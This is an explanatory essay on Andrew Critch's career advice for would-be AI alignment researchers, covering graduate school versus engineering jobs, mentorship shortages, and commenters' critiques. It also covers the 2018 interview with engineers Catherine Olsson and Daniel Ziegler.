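# Andrew Critch's advice on graduate school as a route into AI alignment, and the "PhD or programming?" debate

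## Critch's 2015 case for graduate school, and where "PhD or programming?" comes from

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what people intend, including systems more capable than people. Much of it concerns future artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Someone who wants to work on aligning AGI can spend about five years on a doctorate or go straight to technical work. A doctorate is the traditional training for a research lead, who chooses research questions and directs others' work on them. Going straight to work more often means becoming a research engineer, who mainly builds and runs experiments, often on questions someone else has chosen. The mathematician Andrew Critch argued for the doctorate in a short 2015 essay, under conditions that narrow the case a good deal.

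The phrase "PhD or programming?" comes from Robert Wiblin and Keiran Harris (2018), not Critch. They used it as the title of a podcast episode for 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice to people who want to do good through their work. In the episode, two engineers, Catherine Olsson and Daniel Ziegler, describe leaving their doctoral programmes for jobs in machine learning. The title could have become associated with Critch because the episode's reading list includes Rob Bensinger's write-up of Critch's career advice. Critch seems never to have published an essay with that title himself. It does not appear among the posts listed for Academian, his older account on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, or among the recent posts of the LessWrong account he now uses for professional writing.

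Andrew Critch did a PhD in mathematics at UC Berkeley from 2008 to 2013. While a student, he cofounded the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning and decision-making. He gave up a postdoctoral position, worked as an algorithmic stock trader in New York, and in 2015 became a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. Since 2017 he has been a research scientist at UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). He wrote the essay *Deliberate Grad School* at the start of his time at MIRI, put it on his own website, and posted it to LessWrong on 4 October 2015.

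### The eight recommendations

Critch was responding to friends who often told him that graduate school is a waste of time for anyone who wants to have a real effect on the world, and that it is better to learn whatever you need by deliberate practice outside any institution. These friends were interested in rationality, in effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money) and in reducing existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects). Critch's title applies their word "deliberate" to graduate school. He grants that a PhD will not make anyone do good, but argues that a self-driven person can use one deliberately to acquire skills and connections, and may get further that way than by many other routes.

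Critch begins with the choice of programme. Mathematics, statistics, philosophy and theoretical computer science tend to leave students a great deal of free time, he writes, provided they can pass the qualifying exams (the tests required before full-time thesis work) without too much studying. Biology and chemistry can require laboratory hours that even very able students cannot shorten. Much of the essay depends on this free time, because students would use it for a good part of what Critch recommends.

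Critch advises spending some of those hours on subjects that matter. His favourite examples are AI safety and the reduction of existential risk, though he does not argue for their importance. A student who cannot write a thesis on such a subject can pick a related, more popular one, meet useful people through it, and study the neglected subject on the side. His own thesis research applied algebraic geometry to machine-learning models, which is related to AI safety but not part of it.

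Graduate students can also use their free time to build something, as Critch did with CFAR. He doubts that a typical nine-to-five job or a startup would have let him volunteer for weeks at a stretch. He says alumni of the workshops went on to create the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, and to bring in a $10 million donation from Elon Musk for AI safety research.

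Critch also argues that graduate school offers practice in speaking to an audience. Talks to friends are poor training, he says, because friends already like you, whereas a teacher has to win over a class of calculus undergraduates. He found the skill especially useful for presenting AI safety research, which was not yet mainstream, because he had to lead audiences step by step through unfamiliar arguments. He recommends organising a seminar for fellow graduate students as a rehearsal for larger research events. To show why such events matter, he cites a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico, organised in part by several graduate students, where FLI brought many researchers together around an open letter and Musk made the donation.

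A top-ten American university also has world experts on many subjects, and students can hear them at departmental colloquia, which are regular research talks. Critch attended those in cognitive science and neuroscience throughout his mathematics PhD and used what he heard in his work at CFAR. He advises students to watch how productive researchers work and to copy whatever suits them. He learned from his adviser, Bernd Sturmfels, that he could finish a paper much faster by passing a draft quickly back and forth with a coauthor than by agonising over each revision before showing it to anyone.

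The final recommendation is to remember that nobody has to stay in academia. A student who does only the research that wins good postdoctoral offers may be unable to work on what matters most, because topics often matter precisely when few people work on them, and such topics may not be fashionable enough to win the offers. Professors run graduate schools, so becoming a professor is the career most students see, and they may judge themselves by its standards without deciding to. Critch got the postdoc he most wanted, then turned away from it to try "earning to give" (taking well-paid work in order to donate the money), and from there went to MIRI.

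### What the argument compares

Critch asks readers to work out the most useful version of graduate school that they could "reliably" make for themselves before deciding whether to go. He does not claim that the average PhD is a good use of five years. His friends were unfairly comparing a passive student who just follows an institution's requirements with a disciplined self-teacher who practises exactly what needs practising. Critch's approach makes the comparison fairer by giving the student credit for discipline too.

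The correction can go too far, though, because Critch mostly compares graduate school with ordinary versions of the alternatives, when they should also be judged at their best. The freedom of a mathematics PhD, which let him help start CFAR, is a large advantage over a typical office job, a smaller one over a year of independent work funded by savings or a grant, and hardly any over a job doing alignment research all day. Critch's claim is still defensible because he qualifies it ("perhaps more so than many alternatives"), but a reader who applies his test only to graduate school will get a biased answer.

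Restricting the advice to self-driven people raises another problem, because self-direction makes both paths more valuable and so cannot settle the choice between them. Someone who can turn a loosely supervised degree into a research apprenticeship, and found an organisation along the way, would probably learn a great deal outside a university too. The deciding factor could be what a university offers that even a very determined person would struggle to arrange alone, such as a stipend, undergraduates to teach, or a few years working closely with a good researcher. We can call this academic leverage, meaning the use of a university's teachers, peers, funding and name to learn or achieve more than one could alone. Most of the eight recommendations are ways to get it.

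The university's name matters little to Critch's argument, and he never claims in the essay that employers, funders or colleagues will want to see the degree. He comes closest when he discusses postdoctoral offers, but there he advises students to stop letting them steer their research. This is unusual for a defence of the doctorate. If the benefits lie in time, company and practice, then a student who had them for four years and left without a thesis would have lost little, and any other institution that provided them would serve as well, though Critch does not draw this conclusion. The credential may have mattered more in his career than in his argument, since he mentions offers of faculty and research positions in mathematics, mathematical biosciences and philosophy, which universities seldom make to people without a doctorate.

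Critch is also writing for a narrow audience. He says that graduate school is far from being for everyone, and he directs his closing advice at people who had seriously considered it but dropped the idea because "do something more useful" felt like a compelling reason. The advice gives them grounds to reconsider, but it is much less useful to a programmer who never wanted a PhD and wonders whether alignment work requires one.

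### What graduate students said about free time

CFAR recommended *Deliberate Grad School* to its readers in 2015 and chose the tip about flexible programmes as its sample. Critch cofounded CFAR, so the endorsement carries little weight, but the sample was well chosen because that tip drew the sharpest disagreement on LessWrong. The essay received 155 comments there. A large share of them belonged to an argument about academic philosophy that moved on to whether numbers exist. A fair number of the rest were first-hand accounts from people who had been through graduate programmes.

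Critch's tip depends on having free time and exams that need little studying, and a commenter called eli_sennesh objected to both. The commenter had never met anyone in a rigorous programme who had free time and could pass the exams with little studying, and said Critch's description might fit "a narrow slice of lucky individuals". The objection was partly hearsay, because the commenter had gone only as far as a master's degree and was reporting what academic acquaintances said.

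People with direct experience then gave conflicting accounts of qualifying exams and doctoral workloads. A doctoral student in computer science at Stanford had found the exams really easy, studied for two weeks at most, and spent the rest of the time on research and a few classes. This student had a fellowship and could work on anything, but would have trouble getting an academic job if the research was uninteresting after five years. A physicist from a top-five department said that everyone there passed and that about half chose to take the exam in their first year. By contrast, a former computer science student at the University of Buffalo recalled seven exams, five lasting half a day each and two lasting twenty-four hours each. Students there took four classes a semester and taught at least one for the first two years, few began research before the third year, and the average doctorate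 took eight years. The University of California, Los Angeles once tested its computer science students on the entire field in two five-hour exams on consecutive days, until the department concluded that the exams prepared nobody for research and drove out good people.

Several of these commenters gave money as the explanation. eli_sennesh described easy exams as something like economic privilege, because poor departments use exams to thin out their students and rich, prestigious ones don't need to. The Buffalo student said that only two professors in the department had grants, so there were few research projects for a new student to join. If they are right, the particular department and its funding seem to matter at least as much as the discipline, which is how Critch's tip sorts programmes. The Stanford and Buffalo students were in the same discipline but had almost nothing else in common,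 and Critch himself was in the mathematics department at Berkeley. His advice about experts already assumes a top-ten university, and judging by the thread, his advice about free time may need a similar assumption.

Funding also affects how students spend their time after their exams. One commenter explained that most good American programmes cover tuition and pay a stipend, then about $25,000 a year, and that students may have to teach or work in a professor's laboratory in return. One statistics student's department expected doctoral students to teach every semester except in their first and last years. The student managed, with some effort, to get out of about half of those appointments, mainly because grading took so much time, but also because industry internships paid better and provided research experience. Critch counts teaching as a benefit, and at least one reader agreed, finding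 it a better way than most to learn public speaking because teachers have something to communicate and can later measure how much of it their students understood. A semester or two of teaching calculus is good practice, but by the eighth, students are mostly teaching to keep their stipend.

Critch lists only theoretical computer science among the flexible fields. A commenter who sided with eli_sennesh added that computer science in general involves a lot of laboratory work, which comes in huge blocks instead of on a steady schedule. Students who want to do alignment research by training and testing models may therefore have days more like a chemist's than like those of Critch, a mathematician.

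One reader asked whether a student with secure funding could simply read interesting books until something publishable turned up. The physicist called this a red flag and wrote that research in the sciences is about one per cent big idea, while the rest is slow grinding to see whether the idea works, with weekly meetings to get unstuck. A neglectful adviser might leave a student alone for seven years or so, but this is a common way to fail, and the department eventually notices the lack of progress and sends the student away with a master's degree.

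Critch's essay mentions his adviser once, in connection with drafts, and doesn't discuss how to choose one. A commenter argued that students who don't attach themselves to a powerful and wise mentor are doing graduate school wrong. The commenter had a friend whose adviser insisted on submitting a paper to the journal *Science*, which accepted it even though the friend had little hope for it. The adviser was using research taste, the ability to judge whether a research question is worth pursuing, which seems hard to learn from a colloquium. The Buffalo student was sceptical, having seen only advisers there who used students as labour and delayed their graduation as long as possible, or who cheered students on and put their own names on the papers. Critch wrote more about mentors in later posts.

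### The planning fallacy, and one career as evidence

Another commenter objected to the decision rule itself, warning that anyone who decides by imagining the most useful version of graduate school will commit the planning fallacy, the well-documented tendency to underestimate how long one's own plans will take and how much will go wrong. Critch's word "reliably" is meant to prevent this, but it only weakly protects against it, because the fallacy distorts people's sense of what they can reliably do. Plans to study independently have the same weakness, perhaps to a greater degree, because there is no department to notice when they slip. A sensible fix would be to start from what happened to recent students in the same department (how long they took, how much they taught, what they did outside their theses) and adjust cautiously from there. Nobody in the thread replies as the essay's author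 to this objection or to the one about free time.

A bad estimate can waste years. The commenter who explained stipends added that what a PhD really takes is about five years of one's life. Critch spent seven years in graduate school, because he first enrolled in a doctorate at the University of Toronto and left with a master's. How much five or seven years matter depends on a person's timelines, meaning their estimate of how long it will be until AGI or similarly powerful AI. Critch does not discuss timelines in the essay, so his advice is the same for a reader who expects AGI in eight years as for one who expects it in forty.

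Critch's evidence that deliberate graduate school works is his own career and a few things that grew out of it. The most striking results are several steps removed from the PhD. He used his free time to help start CFAR, CFAR ran workshops, some attendees created FLI, and Musk made the donation at FLI's conference. Each link is plausible, but other people did most of the work along the way, and Critch's account doesn't show whether CFAR would have started anyway if its founders had held ordinary jobs. Critch also uses the donation twice, to support both using free time and organising seminars, so his eight recommendations rest on fewer separate successes than they seem to. People who tried the same thing and drifted did not write essays about it, and Critch was the kind of person for whom the advice was most likely to work, a strong mathematician at a leading department with a project he badly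 wanted to pursue.

Looking back, Critch thinks he might have done more valuable work during his PhD if he had decided in advance not to do a typical postdoc. This supports his last recommendation, as he intends, but it is also the best evidence in the essay for the commenters' worries. Critch had the flexible programme, the good adviser and the outside project, and the expectations of an academic career still shaped his research for longer than he now thinks they should have.

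## Critch's later advice: scarce mentors, Berkeley and learning before producing

In 2015 Critch told students who could not write a thesis on AI safety to study it on the side, but a year later he was offering to find some of them an adviser. More professors had become willing to supervise alignment research, but far more people wanted to do it than the field's few researchers could mentor. Much of Critch's career advice from 2016 to 2018 is about how to get started despite this shortage.

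### The offer to Berkeley students

Critch made his offer in a post on his website, *Interested in AI Alignment?* The post was online by 9 October 2016, when MIRI published its *October 2016 Newsletter*; the Future of Life Institute's copy of the newsletter lists it. Anyone who got into certain programmes at UC Berkeley could email Critch, and he would personally help them find an adviser supportive of alignment research and introduce them to people in Berkeley with related interests. The offer covered doctoral programmes in computer science, mathematics, logic and statistics. For postdocs it covered a wider range of fields, including cognitive science, cybersecurity, economics, evolutionary biology, neuroscience, moral philosophy and mechanism design (the study of rules that lead self-interested people to a good collective result). Students and postdocs at other top schools could qualify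 by transferring.

Critch wrote that two years earlier he could not have confidently promised this, because few tenured professors would take someone on to work on alignment. Advances in machine learning and news coverage of AI's long-term effects had since made senior academics more interested. He still warned that nobody had thirty years of experience in the subject, so anyone who wanted to learn a discipline from someone who had mastered it should look elsewhere.

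Critch would not help anyone get into Berkeley. He could mentor only a limited number of people, and he relied on the ordinary admissions process to pick out the most promising ones. He wrote that getting in was "a reasonable filter" for taking time away from his own research. His 2015 argument had hardly depended on which university a student attended, but he now made admission to Berkeley a condition of his help.

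The filter is attractive because Berkeley's admissions committees do the sorting for Critch. But a mathematics department admits people it expects to do good mathematics. If alignment has no established experts, as Critch says, then nobody on the committee can judge an applicant's aptitude for it, and a place at Berkeley is mainly evidence of general ability. The National Research Council rankings he cites, which put Berkeley second in computer science, fourth in statistics and fifth in mathematics, have the same limitation. His better reasons for choosing Berkeley are about who was nearby. CHAI was just forming there under the computer scientist Stuart Russell, MIRI was two minutes' walk from the campus, and OpenAI and Google Brain, two leading AI laboratories, were both in the Bay Area.

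Critch was offering only to introduce people to professors, who would then supervise them, possibly without knowing much about alignment. He could help more people this way than he could have taught himself, because an introduction takes far less time than supervising a doctorate.

Several years later, a newcomer to the field asked in *notes (from a very jr researcher) on alignment training pipeline* whether this kind of sorting was fair. A senior researcher had told the newcomer that people come to understand the alignment problem for themselves only through one-to-one time with a mentor, not through exercises done alone or with peers. If so, the field can train only as many people as its mentors have time for. The newcomer could accept mentors choosing people on merit but suspected that they chose on credentials, and had never seen anyone argue that admissions staff at top schools were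 trustworthy judges.

One commenter answered that Critch wanted people to earn attention by writing good technical work. Another remembered him promising to take anyone who got into Berkeley as his own student. When someone challenged this, the commenter quoted the Berkeley post. The challenger conceded that Critch did use admission as a filter, but pointed out that he promised only to connect people. The challenger had also said that MIT may be just as hard to get into, but its students can't take courses taught at Berkeley. So Critch had a reason other than prestige to prefer Berkeley students, though by his own account he was also using admission to screen people, which would have excluded someone with a talent for alignment but an unremarkable transcript.

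### Starting without a mentor

Admission to a top university was soon not enough to decide who got Critch's time. Most of the people emailing him about moving into alignment were doctoral students in mathematics at top schools. They had already passed a filter much like Berkeley's, but there were too many for him or most of his colleagues to mentor individually. He wrote *From math grad school to AI alignment* for those who did not want to relocate.

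The post has no date. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, quoted it at the start of his *FAQ* for people entering the field and guessed that it came from 2016 or earlier. It is probably slightly later, because Critch refers back to the Berkeley post and calls the researchers at CHAI, which he joined in 2017, his colleagues. His résumé of February 2017 already lists a job as an AI researcher at UC Berkeley. The post can't be later than 4 January 2021, when Shah published the FAQ.

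Critch describes a chicken-and-egg problem in which too few people work on alignment to mentor newcomers, and newcomers find it hard to enter the field without mentors. He says the only solution is "to start incubating yourself", and he gives mathematics students a sequence of steps for doing so.

They should first learn the basic arguments about AI and existential risk from a short article by Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe, and from *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Then they should browse CHAI's bibliography of technical work and read three to ten papers that interest them. After that, Critch says, they need to develop their technical writing, either by publishing something, "anything", at a top AI or machine-learning conference or by working out their own mathematical or algorithmic ideas for controlling superintelligent AI.

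If the writing impresses people at CHAI, MIRI or the Future of Humanity Institute (an Oxford research centre that has since closed), the student can ask to visit. If one of those groups then wants to mentor the student, the visit may lead to a longer stay, a job or a remote collaboration. Personal mentorship comes at the end of Critch's sequence, after students have shown that they can do some of the work without it.

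A conference paper demands less of the people Critch was trying to protect. Conference reviewers judge it, so a student can arrive at CHAI with some proof of competence that CHAI didn't have to assess. Nobody has vetted a student's independent ideas about superintelligence, so someone at one of the three groups has to read them closely to find out whether they are any good. A student who works on such ideas alone may also spend a year on a mistake that a mentor would have spotted in an afternoon. A conference paper on "anything" does show that its author can do machine learning research, but it may show nothing about alignment. Critch seems content with that, and he later explained why a young researcher's early papers need not be relevant.

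This route is fairer than the Berkeley offer in one respect, because a stranger from an unknown university can follow every step. But the advice is still meant for people who have a strong mathematical background and a stipend to live on while they read.

### Buying time to think

Critch also had advice for people with jobs, which Raymond Arnold, a writer on LessWrong, passed on in *"Taking AI Risk Seriously" (thoughts by Critch)*, a summary of several conversations with Critch published by the end of January 2018. The first half gives Arnold's own views, including timelines that had shortened in two years from anywhere between 25 and 100 years to a feeling that ten was plausible. Arnold admits that an embarrassing share of that estimate came from what respected people seemed to think. The second half paraphrases Critch's ideas in the first person, mostly in Arnold's words.

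Arnold had asked what people who wanted to donate to AI safety work should do. Critch replied, roughly, that anyone with three years of "runway" (savings to live on without a salary) should quit their job, study AI full-time, figure out what to do, and do it. Arnold thought this a little extreme and added conditions. The savings must be enough to live on comfortably. The aim is to study for as long as necessary, perhaps six months to two years, and to finish before starting to worry about money. The advice suits people who can already direct their own study towards vague goals and who aren't in the middle of something comparably important. Arnold takes the underlying idea to be that improving one's ability to think, learn and act is worth more than donating one's last spare dollar.

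In Arnold's paraphrase, Critch has more to do in the next six months than he has time for. He cannot hand the rest to anyone, because some people understand the technical theory but miss the politics between organisations, and others follow the politics but fall behind on the technology. Here he describes a shortage of colleagues he can trust with a complicated assignment, and he thinks people become that useful only by working at it full-time.

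He also thinks that long stretches of thought are more useful than the same number of hours in fragments. He sees scattered half-hours, a four-hour block and a week on a single problem as different in kind. Before giving a question a long stretch, he spends a short time working out whether it would be worthwhile, for example half an hour on how useful four hours would be. He tells students to take advantage of lives already arranged around thinking, which is the same argument from free time that he made in 2015.

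People with an income can buy some of the same freedom. Critch suggests paying for taxis so that you can write on the way, food delivery, a larger monitor or a big paper notebook, a personal trainer, and assistants to run errands, though he found that managing assistants well took a lot of practice. His advice here has a sense of urgency that is missing from *Deliberate Grad School*. He told Arnold that there might be only ten years left, and on that view a five-year doctorate would take half the remaining time. Critch does not draw that conclusion, and a few months later he was again telling young researchers to go to graduate school.

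His study list starts with statistics and calculus, goes on to the multivariable calculus and linear algebra behind machine learning, and ends with the latest publications from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Arnold notes that the aim is to understand the field well enough to make informed choices, whether or not the reader becomes an AI researcher. Critch also recommends writing plans in shared documents and getting comments from two to four people who think differently from one another. If they all agree that a plan makes sense, that is some evidence that it is worth carrying out. He advises starting with generally smart people in one's own circle, then approaching people at various organisations other than the research heads and main spokespeople, who are the busiest. Several such readers could do part of a mentor's job, particularly catching errors, but they are less likely to know which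 problems are worth working on.

Arnold later reposted the summary to the Effective Altruism Forum as *Taking AI Risk Seriously (thoughts by Andrew Critch)*. A reader there, deliberately putting the case more strongly than they believed it, objected that its implied model of how the field should grow might be wrong or even harmful. Arnold replied that the time off was for learning about the alignment problem and the people working on it, not for newcomers to write papers on their own. Afterwards they might write papers, apply for a job in management or operations, or found something new. Arnold also thought most people could find better ways to acquire skills than independent study, and expected Critch to agree.

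The reply answers the worry about hundreds of isolated amateurs writing papers that nobody reads, but it does less to address who gets to take part. Critch grants that large donors can pay for only a few people to spend two or three years thinking, and that it is very hard to tell who deserves the money, so he prefers that people fund themselves. Donors then don't have to choose, but entry to the field depends on savings, which are a worse guide to research ability than a place at Berkeley.

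### The warning about capabilities research

In 2018 many people who worried about AI were instead hearing that they should do capabilities research, which is work to make AI systems more powerful rather than safer. Critch explained in an email what he thought was wrong with this advice. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, published the email with Critch's permission as *Critch on career advice for junior AI-x-risk-concerned researchers* by 21 May 2018, when a newsletter on alignment research linked to it.

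Critch is afraid that these people will feel pressure to pretend, to themselves or to others, that their work is relevant to safety. Companies and university departments would then fill up with people who are "concerned about safety", and everyone would assume that someone was dealing with the problem. He is not afraid that these people will speed up AI a little and so make the future slightly worse, or that they will fail to change their company's culture and lose heart.

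He had seen this happen in other fields. Some environmentalists who care about climate change tell themselves they are working on it when they study the roots of an arbitrary species of tree. When Critch asks how the research will help, they say it seems relevant somehow, or that it might help with something else that might help with the climate. He contrasts them with scientists who have roughly estimated their chances of soon discovering a bacterium that could safely remove excess carbon from the atmosphere. Similarly, among political scientists worried about nuclear war, he contrasts those who extend an obscure voting theorem they don't expect anyone to use with those who start from a particular geopolitical outcome and work backwards to what would bring it about. Critch is happy for society to fund the research on tree roots and the voting theorem, as long as everyone understands that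 the money is supporting intellectual freedom and not preventing a disaster.

Critch thinks a good person near a dangerous technology doesn't make it safer unless they do technical safety research. He adds that the belief that being nearby helps makes competition worse, because people start new AI companies in new places to be near those too. This is in slight tension with his earlier statement that faster capabilities are not what worries him. The two are compatible if he thinks one more employee makes little difference but one more competitor makes a lot, though he doesn't say so.

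Critch's evidence is a set of conversations with scientists in other fields, but he doesn't say how many of them rationalised. He also gives no example of an AI company that relaxed because its staff seemed worried. His question about how a piece of work leads to the outcome is still useful, and researchers can ask it of themselves before others do.

### Learning first

Critch aims the warning at people who give general career advice. He explicitly says he does not want to discourage a worried individual from going into capabilities research. Even in his advice to advisers, he makes an exception for very junior researchers who are using general AI research to build skills for later safety work. For that exception he refers readers to his piece "Leveraging Academia", and the email echoes its title in advising the individual to "leverage academia" by getting into a good graduate school for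 AI research.

Once there, Critch advises, students should not worry too early about contributing to AI safety. They should be in "consume" mode more than "produce" mode, and should choose projects for how well they will improve the student's own understanding of safety. What a student needs to learn may be quite different from what the field needs to discover, and Critch thinks filling gaps in a student's own understanding is enough to justify their first results. When students have learned enough to contribute, they should start looking for results that others would find useful and thinking about the social effects of producing them.

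This advice protects students from the self-deception that Critch describes, because students who say "I am doing this to learn" don't need to convince themselves that a minor result helps to save the world. It also explains why he would accept a conference paper on any subject from a mathematics student. But Critch doesn't say how students can tell when they are ready to move on, and "I'm still learning" can become a rationalisation too, especially for someone who enjoys capabilities research and has just been offered good pay to continue it. A student could guard against this by setting a date in advance, perhaps the end of the second year, to ask Critch's question about relevance seriously.

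The email also changes which programmes look attractive. A graduate programme in AI research brings students closer to the systems they worry about, but it may leave them less of the free time that Critch valued in 2015.

One commenter on LessWrong mostly agreed with Critch but objected to "consume" mode, arguing that students who spend their early years consuming get no practice at producing valuable research and never find out whether it suits them. The commenter had known people who absorbed huge amounts of material as students and were then completely lost when they had to find and study a new problem. Critch partly anticipates this objection. He calls the first step "learn by doing" and says that a student's way of consuming may be to produce things of little value to anyone else. But the objection still applies to the choice of problem. Someone who picks projects only to fill gaps in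 their own learning gets plenty of practice at carrying out research but little at judging what others need. That judgment is a large part of research taste, and the part a mentor is best placed to correct.

### Whether safety work is a separate kind of work

Another commenter on the email liked the idea of pursuing career growth and AI safety separately but doubted that anyone could sort research so neatly into safety and capabilities. The commenter's example was data efficiency, the ability to learn from fewer examples, which looks like capabilities research and was on no safety agenda the commenter knew of. But a system that has to learn human values from examples will need many of them if it learns inefficiently, and developers racing one another might cut corners when assembling them.

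The commenter also argued that prototypes of safe systems built with current techniques will become obsolete, and that flaws found in one kind of system may not exist in the next. The commenter thought it would be better to identify and advance the capabilities that safe AI needs and dangerous AI does not, and suggested starting with a table comparing rival approaches to AI on properties such as interpretability (how well people can understand how a system works) and resistance to inputs designed to fool it. A safety researcher replied that most cells would read "no" or "maybe if we did more research", because researchers were still looking for any competitive approach that had a hope of providing even one of those properties.

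If the commenter is right about data efficiency, Critch's worry becomes more serious. The argument that better data efficiency might help a system learn values, and so might help make it safe, has the same form as the tree researcher's argument that studying roots might help with the climate. It could well be true, and the commenter saw arguments on both sides. But where the boundary between safety and capabilities is blurred, people can make a plausible safety argument for almost any capabilities project, and the project's label doesn't show whether the person doing it has checked that argument.

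Another commenter questioned whether a field can do without people who rationalise. The commenter supposed that 20 per cent of researchers make 80 per cent of the important advances, and that a fifth of that group, who choose their problems strategically, make 80 per cent of those. Four per cent of the field would then make 64 per cent of its important advances. The commenter preferred to make the field as large as possible and accept that most entrants won't be strategic, since they would still contribute the other 36 per cent. Telling people to stay away until they can do important work might shrink the field and turn it into a contest for status, although this would matter less to someone with very short timelines.

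The percentages are an assumption, and the argument works only if the unstrategic majority does no harm. Critch fears that this majority does harm by making it look as if people are addressing the problem. A larger field also needs more mentors, and if strategic researchers are as rare as the commenter says, most of the available mentors will never have learned to ask whether their own work was relevant.

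## The engineering route: Olsson and Ziegler's 2018 interview

In his email, Critch told worried newcomers to get into a good graduate school and learn by doing. About six months later, in the podcast episode by Wiblin and Harris, the engineers Catherine Olsson and Daniel Ziegler said they were learning more in their jobs than a PhD would have taught them. Their interview reflects hiring at a few laboratories in 2018, before AI systems could do much of research engineers' daily coding.

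### Two ways out of a PhD

Daniel Ziegler studied computer science at MIT, where he researched formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that a program behaves as intended. He helped prove that a file system would never lose data. He had hardly any experience of machine learning when he applied for doctorates in it, but Stanford accepted him. He took leave after two weeks. He had a lot to learn before he could do useful research, and he had no ideas of his own about which safety research was worth doing. He expected to find small projects that "rhymed with AI safety" but made little difference. He also had a health scare at the time, which turned out to be a false alarm.

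Ziegler took a couple of months to think, helped a little with a project at CHAI, and decided to try for a job as a research engineer because he liked building things. He asked Dario Amodei, who led OpenAI's safety team, what to study. Amodei sent him a list of about fifty key papers in deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error to earn a reward. Ziegler worked from the list for about six weeks with a housemate, reading one or two papers a day and reimplementing a handful of the algorithms. OpenAI and MIRI both offered him jobs. In May 2018 he became the first research engineer on OpenAI's safety team.

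Catherine Olsson also went to MIT, where she studied computer science and brain and cognitive science, and then began a PhD in computational neuroscience at New York University. She stayed for three years, one more than she wanted, because the university was less lenient than Stanford about taking leave. For a long time she couldn't tell why she was unhappy, since the lab and the project seemed good. She later decided that the work was too solitary and too slow, and that she had never had a particular discovery in mind.

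In the spring of 2016, Olsson wrote to Greg Brockman, a cofounder of OpenAI whom she knew slightly from MIT, to ask whether he had any jobs. OpenAI gave her a trial project to do in her afternoons and evenings, then hired her as a software engineer. She first worked on an ambitious attempt to turn any computer game into a training environment for AI, but researchers never adopted it. She then worked on a way to measure the progress of AI players of the game Dota 2. By the time of the interview, she was at Google Brain, on a team studying adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes that make a system misjudge them.

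### Practising the job itself

Both engineers told listeners to practise the tasks their work would require and to fill gaps in their knowledge as they came up. Olsson's rule was to replace "learn X" with "learn to do X". Someone trying to make a certain algorithm play Atari games can tell when they have finished, unlike someone trying to learn reinforcement learning. The most common failure she saw was people trying to "get good at" machine learning, reading a great deal, and ending up ready for no particular job.

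*ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018), the step-by-step guide Olsson wrote for 80,000 Hours to go with the episode, describes Ziegler's six weeks more fully. Ziegler and his housemate read 20 to 30 of the papers, spending about an hour and a half reading each one and half an hour discussing it. They put most of their effort into code, spending two to ten days on each algorithm and testing it on easy tasks before hard ones. They tried to match the performance of OpenAI's published code for only one algorithm.

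That algorithm, PPO, took them well over a week. Ziegler told Wiblin and Harris that they spent a week on a single bug, which they traced to a function in TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, that was silently blocking part of the signal the network learns from. Their version also performed far worse than OpenAI's because the two programs prepared the game's images slightly differently, which mattered more than some of the bugs.

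Papers often leave such details out, so Olsson recommended going through working code line by line and asking why its authors had made each choice. She was warier than Ziegler of reimplementing papers, because beginners may not know how to start or whether they are making progress. She suggested they take a practical online course. She had never implemented PPO, since none of her projects had required it.

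The advice she repeated most was to write down a concrete plan and show it to someone who already does the job, who would probably say that half of it was unnecessary. Commenting on a plan takes an expert far less time than mentoring, so this also helps with the shortage of mentors. Ziegler got more than comments, though, because the head of the team he wanted to join told him what to study, and the team then interviewed him.

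### Why there were jobs for engineers

OpenAI's safety team had more ideas than its scientists could test. Before Ziegler arrived, the team had taught a simulated robot leg to do a backflip by showing a person a few hundred pairs of attempts and asking which was better in each, so nobody had to write a formula for a good backflip, which is surprisingly difficult. By 2018 the team was trying to extend the method to systems that use language. Ziegler built and tested prototypes, which gave scientists such as Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving more time to think about the ideas. The team had about six members and had just advertised for a software engineer, with no machine-learning experience required, to do work such as building a website to collect training data from people.

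Olsson explained these openings with the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's notion of a paradigm, which she took to mean a set of questions and the tools researchers agree will make progress on them. The study of adversarial examples had a paradigm, so a competent engineer could pick up an open problem, although she thought the field would soon have to move on to more realistic threats. Other questions about AI safety had no paradigm yet. They needed people who could work out how to approach questions nobody had explored, and she didn't think humanity knew how to do that reliably.

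Ziegler's failure to find his own question therefore mattered much less at OpenAI than at Stanford. A doctoral student eventually has to come up with something to investigate, but as an engineer he could compare the existing approaches, decide that OpenAI's was the most promising, and join it. He still had to judge whose thinking to rely on, and Olsson challenged him on this by asking what he thought OpenAI's approach was the best approach *to*. She saw AI safety as a community rather than a single field, because some of its members prove theorems about decision-making while others train neural networks, which takes very different skills.

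Ziegler estimated that perhaps 75% of a machine-learning researcher's work was the same as an engineer's: implementing models, running experiments, fixing bugs and seeing what worked. A scientist would also keep up with the literature and think of new research directions. Ziegler made many of the day-to-day decisions himself, such as which experiment to run next, while the scientists mostly supplied the larger ideas.

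His figure is an impression he formed four months into the job. It describes how researchers spend their time, so it doesn't mean that an engineer has three-quarters of a scientist's skills. The remaining quarter of the work depends heavily on research taste, which a doctorate is supposed to develop. Olsson said that choosing and leading a research direction was not yet one of her strengths. Ziegler wanted to develop his own research agenda, and he thought people who could contribute one were probably even harder for his team to replace than engineers were.

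Ziegler seems to have got what he wanted. According to his METR staff biography, *Daniel Ziegler*, he spent three years at OpenAI and then two at the alignment organisation Redwood Research. He then led research on AI agents at METR, which evaluates advanced AI systems, before leaving. A bibliography titled *Daniel M. Ziegler* lists at least 11 papers between 2019 and 2025. Being an author doesn't prove that he chose the questions, but he did a research lead's job at METR, and his biography there mentions no doctorate.

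### Six weeks or six years?

In their introduction to the episode, Wiblin and Harris contrast Ziegler's six weeks of preparation with a PhD that might have taken six years. But he spent those six weeks preparing for a job interview, and he had already been through the academic equivalent when he applied to Stanford. It would be fairer to compare six years in a doctorate with six weeks of study followed by almost six years of work at a laboratory.

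The laboratory might still be better preparation. Olsson and Ziegler both thought they were learning more there, and Ziegler had doubted that he would find anything valuable to do at Stanford for some time. But students also do research during a PhD, and Ziegler said he would have hoped to do useful safety research during his. A student who arrives with a good question and a good adviser could be productive for most of the six years.

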